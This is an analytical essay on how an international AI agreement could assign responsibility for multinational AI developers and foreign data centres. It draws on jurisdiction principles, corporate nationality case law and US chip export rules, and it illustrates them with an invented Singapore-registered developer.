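# Which state answers for a multinational AI developer and its foreign compute

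## One developer, several states

Most companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are multinational. A developer may register in one country, belong to a parent company in another, employ researchers in a third and rent its compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) in a fourth. Treaties bind the states that join them, and their rules bind a private company only when one of those states writes them into its own law and applies that law to the company. Any international agreement on AI therefore raises the question of which state must make each developer and each data centre follow the rules.

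States might agree, for example, that powerful models can go into wide use only after evaluations have found their risks to international security manageable (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). If a developer does all its work in one country, that country's government is the obvious one to answer for it. For multinational developers, the agreement needs an assignment rule, a provision that settles which state answers for which developer. Without one, each government can claim that another is responsible, and a developer whose main ties are to states outside the agreement may escape it altogether.

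### The sample developer

An invented company illustrates the difficulty. It is incorporated in Singapore, and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is managed from Beijing. It carries out its training runs (the computation, often on thousands of chips, that produces a model) in a data centre in Malaysia. An American cloud company runs the data centre and has filled it with American-designed chips. The developer's researchers work in London, and its customers are in the European Union.

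Arrangements much like this exist. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology giants putting billions of dollars into Malaysian data centres. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to rent computing capacity outside China that runs on Nvidia chips, because they feared that Washington would tighten its limits on remote use. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (CNA, 2026) lists Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as facing tighter American restrictions on advanced chips, which aim to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used. Malaysia was meanwhile working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*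 (Teoh, 2026). Three of the sample developer's states were therefore dealing with the same supply of chips in the same month. Their concern was who gets the chips, which is a separate question from who answers for the models that a tenant trains on them.

A company's home state is the state whose nationality it or its parent has. A host state is a state where a foreign company operates or a data centre stands. Malaysia and the United Kingdom are host states of the sample developer. Its home state is less certain because legal rules differ on whether incorporation, seat or control determines a company's nationality. Singapore has a claim, and China may have one too. The American cloud company's home state is the United States, and its host state is Malaysia.

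### What jurisdiction allows

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, property and events. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules for someone, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel obedience. Lawyers often treat the power of courts to decide cases as a separate kind. The British Parliament could use its prescriptive jurisdiction to require any company with researchers in London to report its large training runs anywhere in the world. If British officials then flew to Malaysia and seized the servers used for one of those runs, they would be enforcing the law on another state's territory, which is unlawful without Malaysia's consent.

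The usual starting point for this distinction is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French ship collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, and Turkish nationals died. When the French ship reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted a French national over the deaths, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. But it left states wide discretion to make laws and hold trials at home concerning events abroad.

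The extent of that discretion is debatable. In *Extraterritoriality*, Kamminga (2020) finds that states do not in practice act as if they may legislate on anything that no rule forbids, and concludes that a state needs a sufficient connection to the matter. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, took a similar position in a study annexed to its 2006 report to the United Nations General Assembly. The ban on enforcement abroad is much firmer. The Commission cites Israel's kidnapping of the Nazi criminal Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 as one example of a violation.

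A fact that connects a developer to a state, such as its place of incorporation, is called a connecting factor. International lawyers group these facts under a handful of principles, three of which matter most to AI developers.

Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens in its territory. Malaysia can set conditions for a data centre in Malaysia, regardless of who owns or rents it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, note that governments commonly invoke this principle for data centres. The principle can also cover conduct that takes place partly abroad, because it can be enough that one constituent element of the conduct occurred in the state's territory.

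The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including its companies. The United States and China, for instance, both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data on government request, wherever they store it. Such laws give a government some power over data centres in other countries through the companies that run them. For the United States that power could be extensive, since American companies operate 48 per cent, by investment value, of the 775 data centre projects outside the country that Richardson and colleagues surveyed.

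The effects principle covers conduct by foreigners abroad that has substantial effects in the regulating state. In 1945 an American federal court applied it in an antitrust case against the Aluminum Company of America, and held that a state may impose liability on outsiders for what they do abroad if the consequences fall within its borders. The European Union has since relied on it in competition cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The principle's boundaries are unsettled. American legal doctrine tends to treat effects as part of the territorial principle, but the United Nations study keeps the two separate because the effects principle does not require any of the conduct to occur in the regulating state.

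A government alarmed by a dangerous model might also invoke the protective principle, which concerns foreign threats to a state's essential interests, including its national security. Kamminga calls it a rather uncertain basis because the conditions for using it are ill-defined. These principles overlap, and in practice states choose whichever suits the policies they already prefer. The principles do not single out one state, as the sample developer's list of connecting factors shows.

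| Connecting factor | The sample developer | State or authority | Likely ground for regulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Registered in Singapore | Singapore | Nationality |
| Ownership | Ultimate parent with management in Beijing | China | Nationality, if control or management counts |
| Compute location | Data centre in Malaysia | Malaysia | Territory |
| Data centre operator | American cloud company | United States | Nationality of the operator |
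| Chip origin | Chips of American design | United States | Export controls on the product |
| Staff | Researchers in London | United Kingdom | Territory |
| Market | Customers in the European Union | European Union and its members | Territory for sales; effects for conduct elsewhere |

### What responsibility requires

Five states and the European Union can each find a ground for regulating some part of this company. Jurisdiction permits them to regulate but does not oblige them to, and a government that leaves it unused normally breaks no international rule. Responsibility is the obligation to answer to other states for a breach: to stop it, to promise that it will not recur, and to make reparation for any damage. In an AI agreement, a responsible state is the one that must answer under the agreement for a given developer or cluster of chips.

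General international law does little to settle which state answers for a multinational AI developer. A private company's conduct is not in itself attributable to a state, even if the company has that state's nationality, according to the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary on state responsibility. A state may still have a duty to take care that private actors under its jurisdiction do no serious harm. The International Court of Justice held in its 2025 opinion on climate change that a state that neglects such a duty is responsible for its own failure to regulate.

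But a duty of care needs a legal basis. The climate judges could draw on climate treaties and on a customary obligation to prevent significant harm across borders, while there is less law to draw on for advanced AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states are already obliged to regulate the technology's extreme risks. They derive this obligation from the human right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the possible harm is irreversible. They accept that no legal framework for this currently exists. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. Even if courts accepted the argument, it would place a duty on states in general, and the sample developer has ties to many of them.

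Suppose that this developer completes a training run in Malaysia and releases the model without the evaluations that other countries expect. Singapore's government can reply that nothing happened in Singapore. Malaysia's can reply that it approved a building and cannot see what tenants compute inside it. American officials can describe the cloud company as a landlord, and Chinese officials can describe the developer as a Singaporean firm. The developer has only researchers in London. The European Union can keep the product off its market, but it had no part in supervising the run. All these replies might be accurate. Even if many governments had the power to intervene, other states will struggle to identify a breach unless an agreement has given at least one of these authorities the duty to prevent such a release.

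An agreement could try to close the gap by making every party answer for every developer within its jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice has confirmed that when several states are responsible, an injured state may bring its claim against any one of them without involving the others. In the same opinion, the court acknowledged that when several states contribute to a harm, it is harder to establish how far one state's breach caused it. Inspection is also expensive and unpopular with the companies concerned, so a government that knows five others share its duty has some reason to wait for them to act. Shared responsibility works better as a backup to the responsibility of one state that the agreement names in advance.

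### The tests of a good assignment rule

A usable rule has to give every developer at least one responsible state. This is difficult because a connecting factor can point to a state that has not joined the agreement. If the rule relies on the ultimate parent and China has not joined, no member state answers for the sample developer. The same happens if the rule relies on the location of the compute and Malaysia has not joined. Diplomats can manage the inconvenience of two responsible states, but a developer with none is free to ignore the agreement, and its competitors will notice.

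The responsible state also has to be able to see the activity and stop it. Baker and colleagues, who concentrate on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, say inspectors must check that the developer has described its declared uses of compute accurately and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. Much of the evidence is located with the chips, in network traffic, power readings and the chips' own logs. Employees can provide some of the rest in interviews or by reporting violations on their own initiative. The sample developer's evidence is therefore in Malaysia and London, and a regulator in Singapore would have to ask for most of it.

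Stopping a training run requires enforcement, so the limit from the *Lotus* case applies again. Malaysia can send officials to the site. The United States cannot, but it can order the cloud company's headquarters to cut off a customer and penalise the company at home if it refuses. That power is real but indirect, and Richardson and colleagues are right to warn against confusing a claim of jurisdiction with control. In their account, a claim's effect depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

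Finally, the developer must not be able to change its responsible state easily. If moving is easier than complying, developers will drift towards the state with the weakest requirements. Events in late 2026 give some idea of how fast companies adjust. In mid-November, Chinese firms were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before any new American limits arrived. By 2 December, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026), three of China's largest technology companies were revising their spending plans in response to tighter restrictions on remote access. This is limited evidence, because budgets are easier to move than working clusters and these companies are unusually rich, but it does suggest that a tenant's tie to any one data centre can be short. Registering a new subsidiary takes even less effort. The sample developer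 would find it much harder to replace a team of researchers who would rather stay in London, or to give up the European market.

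## What gives a company its nationality

Corporate nationality is the legal tie between a company and a state. Lawyers and officials use four main tests to establish it: place of incorporation, seat of management, ownership or control, and the headquarters of the ultimate parent. States adopted these tests for different purposes, and one company can have a different nationality under each.

### The tests and their evidence

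Incorporation is the easiest test to apply. A company has the nationality of the state whose law created it, and an extract from that state's companies register is usually enough proof. American and British law generally use this test, as do most investment treaties. It is also the easiest test to get round. A lawyer can register a new company in another state within days and then move contracts, staff and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into it, leaving the old company with its nationality but nothing worth regulating.

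The seat of management is the place where directors make the main decisions. Courts in several continental European countries have traditionally relied on it, and many tax treaties use a similar idea, the place of effective management, when two states both treat a company as resident. The evidence includes board minutes, directors' travel records and the places where senior executives work. But directors can meet wherever they like, and an outside government has difficulty proving that they settled everything beforehand by telephone from another country.

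A company's owners hold its shares. Its controller is whoever can appoint the board or direct its decisions, often an owner but sometimes someone with few shares or none. To prove either ownership or control, officials need the share register of every company in the chain, and for control they also need voting agreements, trust deeds and contracts. Sanctions and investment rules rely heavily on tests of ownership and control. Owners who want to avoid these tests can sell down to 49 per cent, put shares in someone else's name, or replace shares with contracts that give them the same power.

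The United States applies the headquarters test to exports of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. The Bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, introduced the requirement in November 2023. Its officials have to identify the ultimate parent and find its head office, but they do not need to trace every shareholder. A group can escape the requirement by selling the business to a parent in another country or by moving its head office, as Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese founders, did when it moved to Singapore in 2025.

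### Barcelona Traction

The classic authority on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The Court had to decide whether Belgium could exercise diplomatic protection on behalf of Belgians who owned a Canadian company. Under Article 1 of the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006), a state exercises diplomatic protection when a person or company of its nationality is injured and it uses diplomacy or other peaceful means to hold another state responsible.

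Barcelona Traction's founders incorporated it in Toronto in 1911 to develop electricity supply in Catalonia. By 1936, when the Spanish Civil War began, its subsidiaries supplied most of the region's electricity. The company stopped paying interest on its bonds because of the war, and the Spanish authorities later refused to let it send abroad the foreign currency it owed on its sterling bonds. In February 1948, three Spaniards who had recently bought some of these bonds asked a court in the Catalan city of Reus to declare the company bankrupt, and the court did so within three days.

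A court-appointed official then dismissed the senior managers of two subsidiaries. Trustees later cancelled the subsidiaries' shares located outside Spain and created new ones. In 1952 they auctioned the new shares to a newly formed company, which took over the whole business in Spain. Belgium said its nationals held 88 per cent of Barcelona Traction's shares, so it claimed 88 per cent of the group's net value, or about $78 million, plus other losses.

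By fifteen votes to one, the Court held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim, so it never decided whether Spain had acted unlawfully. Spain had directed the measures at the company, which was Canadian, and the judges distinguished a shareholder's interests from a shareholder's rights. The Belgian shareholders had lost money, which harmed their interests, but Belgium had not based its claim on their rights as shareholders, such as the right to vote at general meetings or to receive a declared dividend.

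The Court cited the traditional rule that the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose laws it was incorporated and where it has its registered office. Some governments had required further ties, such as local management or a large local shareholding, before they would help a company. The judges found that no absolute test of a "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. They did not have to decide whether incorporation and a registered office were enough, because Barcelona Traction had other ties to Canada as well. It had kept its registered office, accounts and share registers there for over fifty years, and its board had met there for many of them.

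The judges also worried about the practical consequences of Belgium's argument. If shareholders' states could bring claims, the owner of 1 per cent would have the same access to protection as the owner of 90 per cent. Shares in international companies are scattered and often change hands, so a government that had settled with Canada might then face claims from several other governments over the same events. Belgium and Spain disagreed about who the shareholders were in this case. American nominees had held large blocks of shares during the Second World War to protect the shares if an enemy invaded Belgium, and Spain argued that the nominees were the true owners.

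Belgium's remaining hope was that the Court would pierce the corporate veil, disregarding the company's separate legal existence and dealing with the people behind it. The Court accepted that international law permits this in special circumstances. It drew its examples from national law, where judges pierce the veil to deal with fraud, to protect creditors and other outsiders, or "to prevent the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations". Judges do this more often for outsiders than for shareholders. The Court found that Barcelona Traction still existed legally, although it was in receivership. It also found that Canada had not lost the capacity to protect the company. Canada had protested to Spain for several years and then stopped by choice.

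Belgium wanted to look behind the company to help its owners. A government has a better argument if it looks behind a developer's registration because the developer is using it to escape regulation, since the Court named preventing evasion as one of the uses of veil piercing. The government would still need evidence of evasion in the particular case, beyond a foreign owner and a convenient address.

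### The exception in Article 9

The judgment left open what happens when a company has little more than an address in its state of incorporation. The International Law Commission addressed this in Article 9 of its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, which are not a treaty. Article 9 keeps incorporation as the general rule but makes an exception for a company that has hardly any connection with its state of incorporation and a close one with another state. The Commission reasoned that a state with only a weak link to a company will seldom be willing to protect it.

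Under the first condition, nationals of another state or states must control the company. The sample developer's ultimate parent is managed from Beijing, which suggests Chinese control, but the parent is a company too. Whoever applies the test must either decide the parent's nationality or trace the chain of control up to human beings. If the chain leads to both Chinese founders and foreign funds, lawyers can argue about which of them has control.

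The company must also have no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation. Article 9 sets no minimum for employees or revenue. The sample developer does its training, research and selling elsewhere, so it may have no substantial business in Singapore. But if the Singaporean company signs the contract for the data centre, owns the finished models and collects the customers' payments, its lawyers could make a respectable case that it does substantial business there.

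Finally, the seat of management and the financial control must both be in a single state other than the one where the company is incorporated. If the developer's directors meet in Beijing and its budget is set there, China meets this condition. If its chief executive runs it from London while the money comes from Beijing, the company stays Singaporean. The Commission designed the exception this way so that only one state at a time would have the right of protection.

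All these conditions must hold at once, so the developer remains Singaporean if even one fails. A real sales office in Singapore with a few dozen employees might be enough. Article 9 therefore affects letterbox companies but leaves most multinational groups with the nationality of the state where they are registered.

### From protecting a company to controlling it

The rules on corporate nationality decide which state may act on behalf of a company that a foreign government has injured, whereas an AI agreement must specify which state has to restrain a company that may injure others. Using the same rules for both would be convenient because they already exist and governments understand them. They also nearly always identify exactly one state, and anyone can check the answer in a public register.

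The nationality rule gives a state the right to protect its company but no duty to do so. When Canada gave up on Barcelona Traction, Belgium complained that nobody was left to act. The International Court of Justice answered, "There is no obligation upon the possessors of rights to exercise them." It added that a state alone decides whether to protect its company and when to stop. That discretion is tolerable in diplomatic protection, but a state that was equally free to neglect a dangerous training run would be useless to the other parties to an AI agreement. An agreement that borrowed the nationality rule would therefore have to write the duty separately. International law does this in some places, such as the deep seabed, where mining companies need a sponsoring state that takes on duties to supervise them.

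A company also has opposite incentives when choosing a state to protect it and a state to supervise it. The Court saw nothing unfair in holding investors to their choice of Canada, because founders who pick a foreign state for its tax advantages also take the risk that it will not defend them. A company that chooses a weak protector bears the loss itself, so it has reason to choose carefully. If it chooses a weak supervisor, it benefits while the public in other countries bears the risk.

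In diplomatic protection, a company generally has to keep the same nationality from the injury until its state presents the claim. In *Loewen v. United States*, a bankrupt Canadian company passed its claim to a new Canadian company owned by an American business, and the arbitrators dismissed the case because they considered the claim to have become American. The risk of losing a claim discourages companies from changing nationality during a dispute, but a company with obligations instead of a claim might change nationality to escape them. An AI agreement would therefore have to identify the responsible state as of a particular date, such as the start of a training run, and keep that state responsible until another had accepted the task.

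Article 9's exception is a better model for supervision than its general rule, because a state with no real connection to a company is as badly placed to inspect it as to defend it. But an AI agreement would need to reverse the burden of proof. Article 9 presumes that the state of incorporation is the right one and requires substantial proof to displace it. The agreement could instead accept that state only if the state showed that the developer's managers, records or researchers were within its reach.

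### Investment treaties and companies of convenience

Many investment treaties let a foreign investor bring its own claim against the host government before a panel of arbitrators, instead of depending on a state to protect it. Such a treaty has to define which companies count as foreign. The arbitrators took that definition literally in *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine*, a case at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers these claims.

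Tokios Tokelės was a Lithuanian publisher with a subsidiary in Ukraine. It said that Ukrainian officials had raided the subsidiary's finances, seized documents and brought baseless lawsuits after it published a favourable book about the opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko in January 2002. Ukrainians owned 99 per cent of the publisher and made up two-thirds of its management. Ukraine objected that the claimant was really a Ukrainian business suing its own government. Kjos (2004) writes in *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine, Decision on Jurisdiction of April 29, 2004* that no ICSID tribunal had previously had to decide whether citizens of the host state could use the system through a foreign company that they owned and mostly controlled.

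The majority let the case proceed. The treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania covered "any entity established" in Lithuania under Lithuanian law, and the publisher qualified. Another part of the treaty used a control test to extend protection to companies from third countries, but the majority refused to use that test to take protection away. It added that the seat of management gave the same result, because official documents recorded an address in Vilnius. A recorded address is fairly weak evidence of where anybody made decisions, and relying on it shows how a seat test can turn back into a check of the register.

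The arbitrators also declined to pierce the corporate veil. They found no fraud, and the publisher could not have been set up to exploit the treaty, since it was founded six years before the treaty came into force. Prosper Weil, the tribunal's president, dissented, warning that interpreting arbitrators' powers too broadly would encroach on domestic courts and diplomatic protection. *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine*, a case record from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, lists the final outcome as a decision in favour of Ukraine.

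States that dislike this result can add a denial-of-benefits clause to their treaties. The investment treaty between Ukraine and the United States allows each state to refuse protection to a company if nationals of a third country control it and it has no substantial business in the state where it is registered. The Energy Charter Treaty contains a similar clause. The clause in the treaty between the United States and Argentina also covers companies controlled by the refusing state's own nationals, which was the situation in *Tokios Tokelės*. The tribunal's majority in that case treated the lack of such a clause in the Lithuanian treaty as a deliberate choice.

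These denial-of-benefits clauses resemble Article 9, which assigns a company to another state when its conditions are met, but they only withdraw the company's protection without assigning the company to any state. An AI agreement with such a clause could deny a letterbox developer the advantages of membership, such as access to chips, but would need another provision to name the state that answers for the developer. Investment law also offers little guidance on how Article 9 would work in practice. *The Relevance of the 2006 Draft Articles* (2026) notes that investment tribunals have not explicitly applied the Commission's articles.

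### Security rules that trace the owners

When governments fear an adversary, they rely less on where a company is registered and more on who owns it. During both world wars, they traced companies to enemy owners and seized their property. The judges in Barcelona Traction treated the laws behind these seizures as a product of economic warfare, not as a general guide to nationality. American rules on AI investment and chip exports now apply similar ownership tests in peacetime.

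The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October 2026 and open for comment until 7 December, would require American investors to report some foreign technology deals and would ban others. According to *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, the ban would extend to investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The definition of "covered foreign person" determines which companies count.

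Under the regulations in force since January 2025, a company active in one of the listed technologies is generally covered if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, has its principal place of business there, or is at least half owned by persons with such ties. A separate provision covers some companies elsewhere that depend on Chinese affiliates for most of their revenue, profit or spending. Congress changed the definition in the law that the proposed rule would implement. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the new law drops the financial test and relies on direct or indirect ownership of 50 per cent. Pillsbury, another law firm, points to an addition that may matter more, which covers companies "subject to the direction or control" of certain persons, including entities located in a country of concern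 and members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee.

Under Article 9, a company's nationality shifts from its state of incorporation only if every condition is met, but a single Chinese connection can bring a company within the American definition. A developer that moves its registration to Singapore can still fall within that definition because of where its headquarters are, who its shareholders are or who gives it instructions.

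That breadth suits a rule addressed to American investors. If the Treasury includes a company that is only loosely Chinese, some Americans lose an investment opportunity, but nobody has to persuade Beijing to accept responsibility for the company. Investors do most of the work of finding out whether the rule applies. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) expects companies to face layers of questions when they assess whether the new rule covers a deal. The definition would be too broad for deciding which state answers for a developer, because if every government used one like it, several could claim that the same developer belonged to another state.

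The American export rules contain a narrower ownership test, known as the affiliates rule. It builds on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations, directly or through other companies. The rule adds stakes together, so it also covers a company in which two listed organisations each own 25 per cent.

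The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns half of company A, which owns half of company B, which owns half of company C. A is restricted because of its owner, B because of A, and C because of B, even though the listed company's economic share in C is only 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If A sells enough of B to reduce its stake to 49 per cent, and no other restricted owner makes up the difference, the rule no longer covers B or C.

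ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a law firm's summary of the Bureau's guidance, explains that a company can fall outside this rule if listed organisations own less than half of it, even if one of them controls it. Exporters should still investigate further if they find a large minority stake or shared directors. They can no longer rely on the government's list of restricted parties, because it does not name every affiliate. If they apply for a licence and cannot establish the ownership percentages, they have to describe how they tried. The firm's lawyers wondered how officials would decide such cases without knowing the percentages either.

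The affiliates rule is currently suspended. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it on 10 November for one year. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. The headquarters test remains in force, and the Bureau used it again in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

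### Some real developers

Google DeepMind is a laboratory spread across more than one company. DeepMind Technologies Limited is on the British companies register and has its registered office in London. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged its work with that of Google Brain, a research group inside Google's American business. Their ultimate parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California.

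DeepMind Technologies is British by incorporation, and American by ownership and by the headquarters of its parent. Its seat is harder to place because the company has its own directors and large research teams in London, but decisions about budgets and products may come from California. Article 9 would still treat it as British because it does substantial business in the United Kingdom. Applying the incorporation test in an AI agreement would also require establishing which company carried out a given training run. If it was Google's American company, DeepMind's British registration would be irrelevant, even if most of the researchers worked in London.

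Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has a structure common among Chinese technology groups. Its annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission describe the listed parent, Alibaba Group Holding Limited, as a Cayman Islands holding company. The group's headquarters are in Hangzhou, and subsidiaries in China do most of the work. Because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in some internet businesses, the group also uses variable interest entities, which Chinese citizens or their companies legally own but which Alibaba controls through contracts that also give it most of the economic benefit.

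A test that counted only shares would separate those entities from the group that runs them. It would also be hard to apply at the top of the group, because investors around the world hold the shares. Alibaba's filings also describe a partnership, made up largely of its senior managers, that has the right to nominate a majority of the board without owning a majority of the shares. Tests based on seat, control or headquarters would all treat the group as Chinese, while a test based on ownership may not link it to any state.

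ByteDance, the developer of the Doubao chatbot and creator of TikTok, is a more extreme example. It too has a Cayman holding company and headquarters in Beijing, so it is plainly Chinese under the headquarters test. In a 2024 US court filing, it said that global institutional investors owned about 58 per cent of it, its Chinese founder 21 per cent and its employees 21 per cent. Even if all the employees were Chinese, they and the founder would hold only 42 per cent. ByteDance would then be Chinese under a 50 per cent ownership test only if Chinese institutions held at least another 8 per cent.

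The Cayman Islands are a British overseas territory, and the United Kingdom conducts their foreign relations. An agreement that relied on the parent's place of incorporation could therefore make the United Kingdom responsible for Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest AI developers. The British government seems unlikely to want that responsibility, and China seems unlikely to accept British inspectors. If the United Kingdom joined the agreement without extending it to the Cayman Islands, the rule might leave no state responsible for either company.

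Mistral AI is a simpler case. Its place of incorporation, seat and Paris headquarters are all in France, and it has no parent company. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in a 2025 funding round, but its stake of about 11 per cent is well short of control. Only an ownership test that added up the stakes of many foreign investors might cast doubt on Mistral's French nationality, and the result would have to be recalculated after each funding round.

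### The sample developer

The sample developer's position is closer to ByteDance's than to Mistral's. The answers below assume that the developer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing and owns most of it through the chain.

| Test or rule | Answer for the sample developer | Fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | A new company registered elsewhere |
| Seat of management | China or Singapore | Where the developer's own directors decide |
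| Ownership or control | China, if Chinese nationals own or control the parent | The parent's shareholders and voting rights |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | China | A new head office or a new parent |
| Article 9 | Singapore, unless every condition for China is met | Substantial business in Singapore |
| US outbound investment definition | Covered because of the Chinese parent | Sale to owners without Chinese ties |
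| US affiliates rule | No effect during the suspension | The rule's return, if listed organisations own at least half |

The case for Singapore is the best documented but perhaps the least substantial. If the developer brought a claim under an investment treaty with a definition like Lithuania's, it could present itself as Singaporean. An American exporter would still need a licence to sell it advanced chips because its headquarters are in Beijing. These results are consistent because the treaty concerns the company's legal status, while the export rule concerns who might benefit from the chips.

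For an AI agreement, the headquarters of the ultimate parent is probably the strongest of the four tests. It is harder to move than a registration and easier to verify than a complete list of shareholders, and the government there can pressure the people who set the group's budget. But none of the four tests makes the developer Malaysian or British, even though the evidence of its training runs is in Malaysia and the United Kingdom. A rule based on nationality would also fail altogether if China and Singapore both stayed out of the agreement.

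## Obligations attached to where the compute stands

A rule based on the location of compute would make Malaysia answer for the sample developer's training runs, whatever the nationality of the developer or its parent. The rule's main attraction is that only Malaysia can send officials to the site. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) calls this territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and notes that every state, large or small, has it.

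### Large, fixed and few

A data centre for training AI is hard to hide. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) says that one can need hundreds of megawatts of electricity, as well as transformers, cooling equipment and often a great deal of water. Cruzes, a network engineer, points out that power grids and permits take much longer to arrange than computers. The owner therefore has to deal with local authorities long before the chips arrive, and cannot move the site when the law changes.

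The largest sites are also few. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction. Their combined capacity was equivalent to about 12 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. An international inspectorate could visit that many sites every year.

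But these sites accounted for only about 27 per cent of the AI compute deployed worldwide, which implies a total of some 44 million H100s. Training a powerful model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 58,000 H100s for 100 days, or little more than 0.1 per cent of the world total. This assumes that the run achieves 40 per cent of an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, as a well-run job might. An average site on Epoch's list could finish the run in a month, but so could a few smaller sites that the list leaves out.

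A data centre is also harder to move than the developer using it. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers in other countries could usually send their training jobs to American data centres without much loss of performance. The sample developer could train its next model in Thailand or Texas, and under a location rule the responsible state would change whenever it moved its training to another country.

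### What a host state can do

Licensing is the first power a host state can use, and probably its strongest. A large data centre needs permission to build and a connection to the grid, and the host can attach conditions to both. Singapore approved almost no new data centres between 2019 and early 2022 because of the electricity they consumed, so even a small state can turn away rich applicants. A licence could require the operator to report its largest customers and admit inspectors. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway already requires operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Some draft AI treaties would have states register clusters of chips.

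Inspectors can then compare the site with its paperwork, on whatever terms the host's law sets. Counting chips in person matters because trade records can be badly wrong. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs services sometimes classify the same shipment differently, but a gap that large suggests that Malaysian officials could not rely on export declarations to determine which chips were still in the country.

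The host can cut off the electricity quickly, but many data centres have generators with enough fuel for a day or more, and a longer cut also stops the work of every other tenant, which may include hospitals and banks. Developers save copies of an unfinished model at regular intervals, so they would lose some hours of work and could resume elsewhere. The host would usually do better to order the operator to disconnect one customer, and to cut the power only if the operator refuses.

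Officials can also seize the chips to keep them out of later runs, but they cannot recover a model that has already left the country. Even a very large model can reach London over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour, so all these powers are most useful before a run ends. Seizure may also be expensive, because an investment treaty may let a foreign owner claim compensation for expropriation. Arbitrators generally accept that a state need not pay for enforcing a genuine safety rule that treats everyone alike, so the host is safer if it writes its powers into the licence before construction.

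### What it cannot see

Malaysian officials can tell from outside that a building draws 100 megawatts, but not whose computing job is running there. The operator knows which customer pays for the chips, though that customer may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, and its contract may include nothing about the model.

A host with detailed electricity readings might be able to tell that someone is training a large model. Cruzes describes the power demand of training as high and bursty, because thousands of chips work in step, and that of inference (running a finished model for its users) as steadier. The host would still not know whether the model was being trained to forecast the weather or to write computer viruses, because the two jobs can have much the same power demand.

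To calculate how many operations a run used, officials need to know how many chips it used, how many hours they ran and how heavily they were used. The first two figures are in the operator's records, and the third is in the chips' logs or held by the customer. Operators keep such figures confidential. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from the big cloud companies, and none could or would say how many AI chips any location had.

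The host state is even less able to observe a model's abilities. The sample developer's researchers test the model in London, and Malaysia may have few officials who could interpret the results. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a firm's headquarters nor production on a state's territory is enough to establish government control. Vietnam, for instance, hosts four of the supply-chain activities they record, but Vietnamese firms are linked to only one. A host in that position has little influence over the companies that understand what happens at the sites it controls.

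### Where AI compute stands

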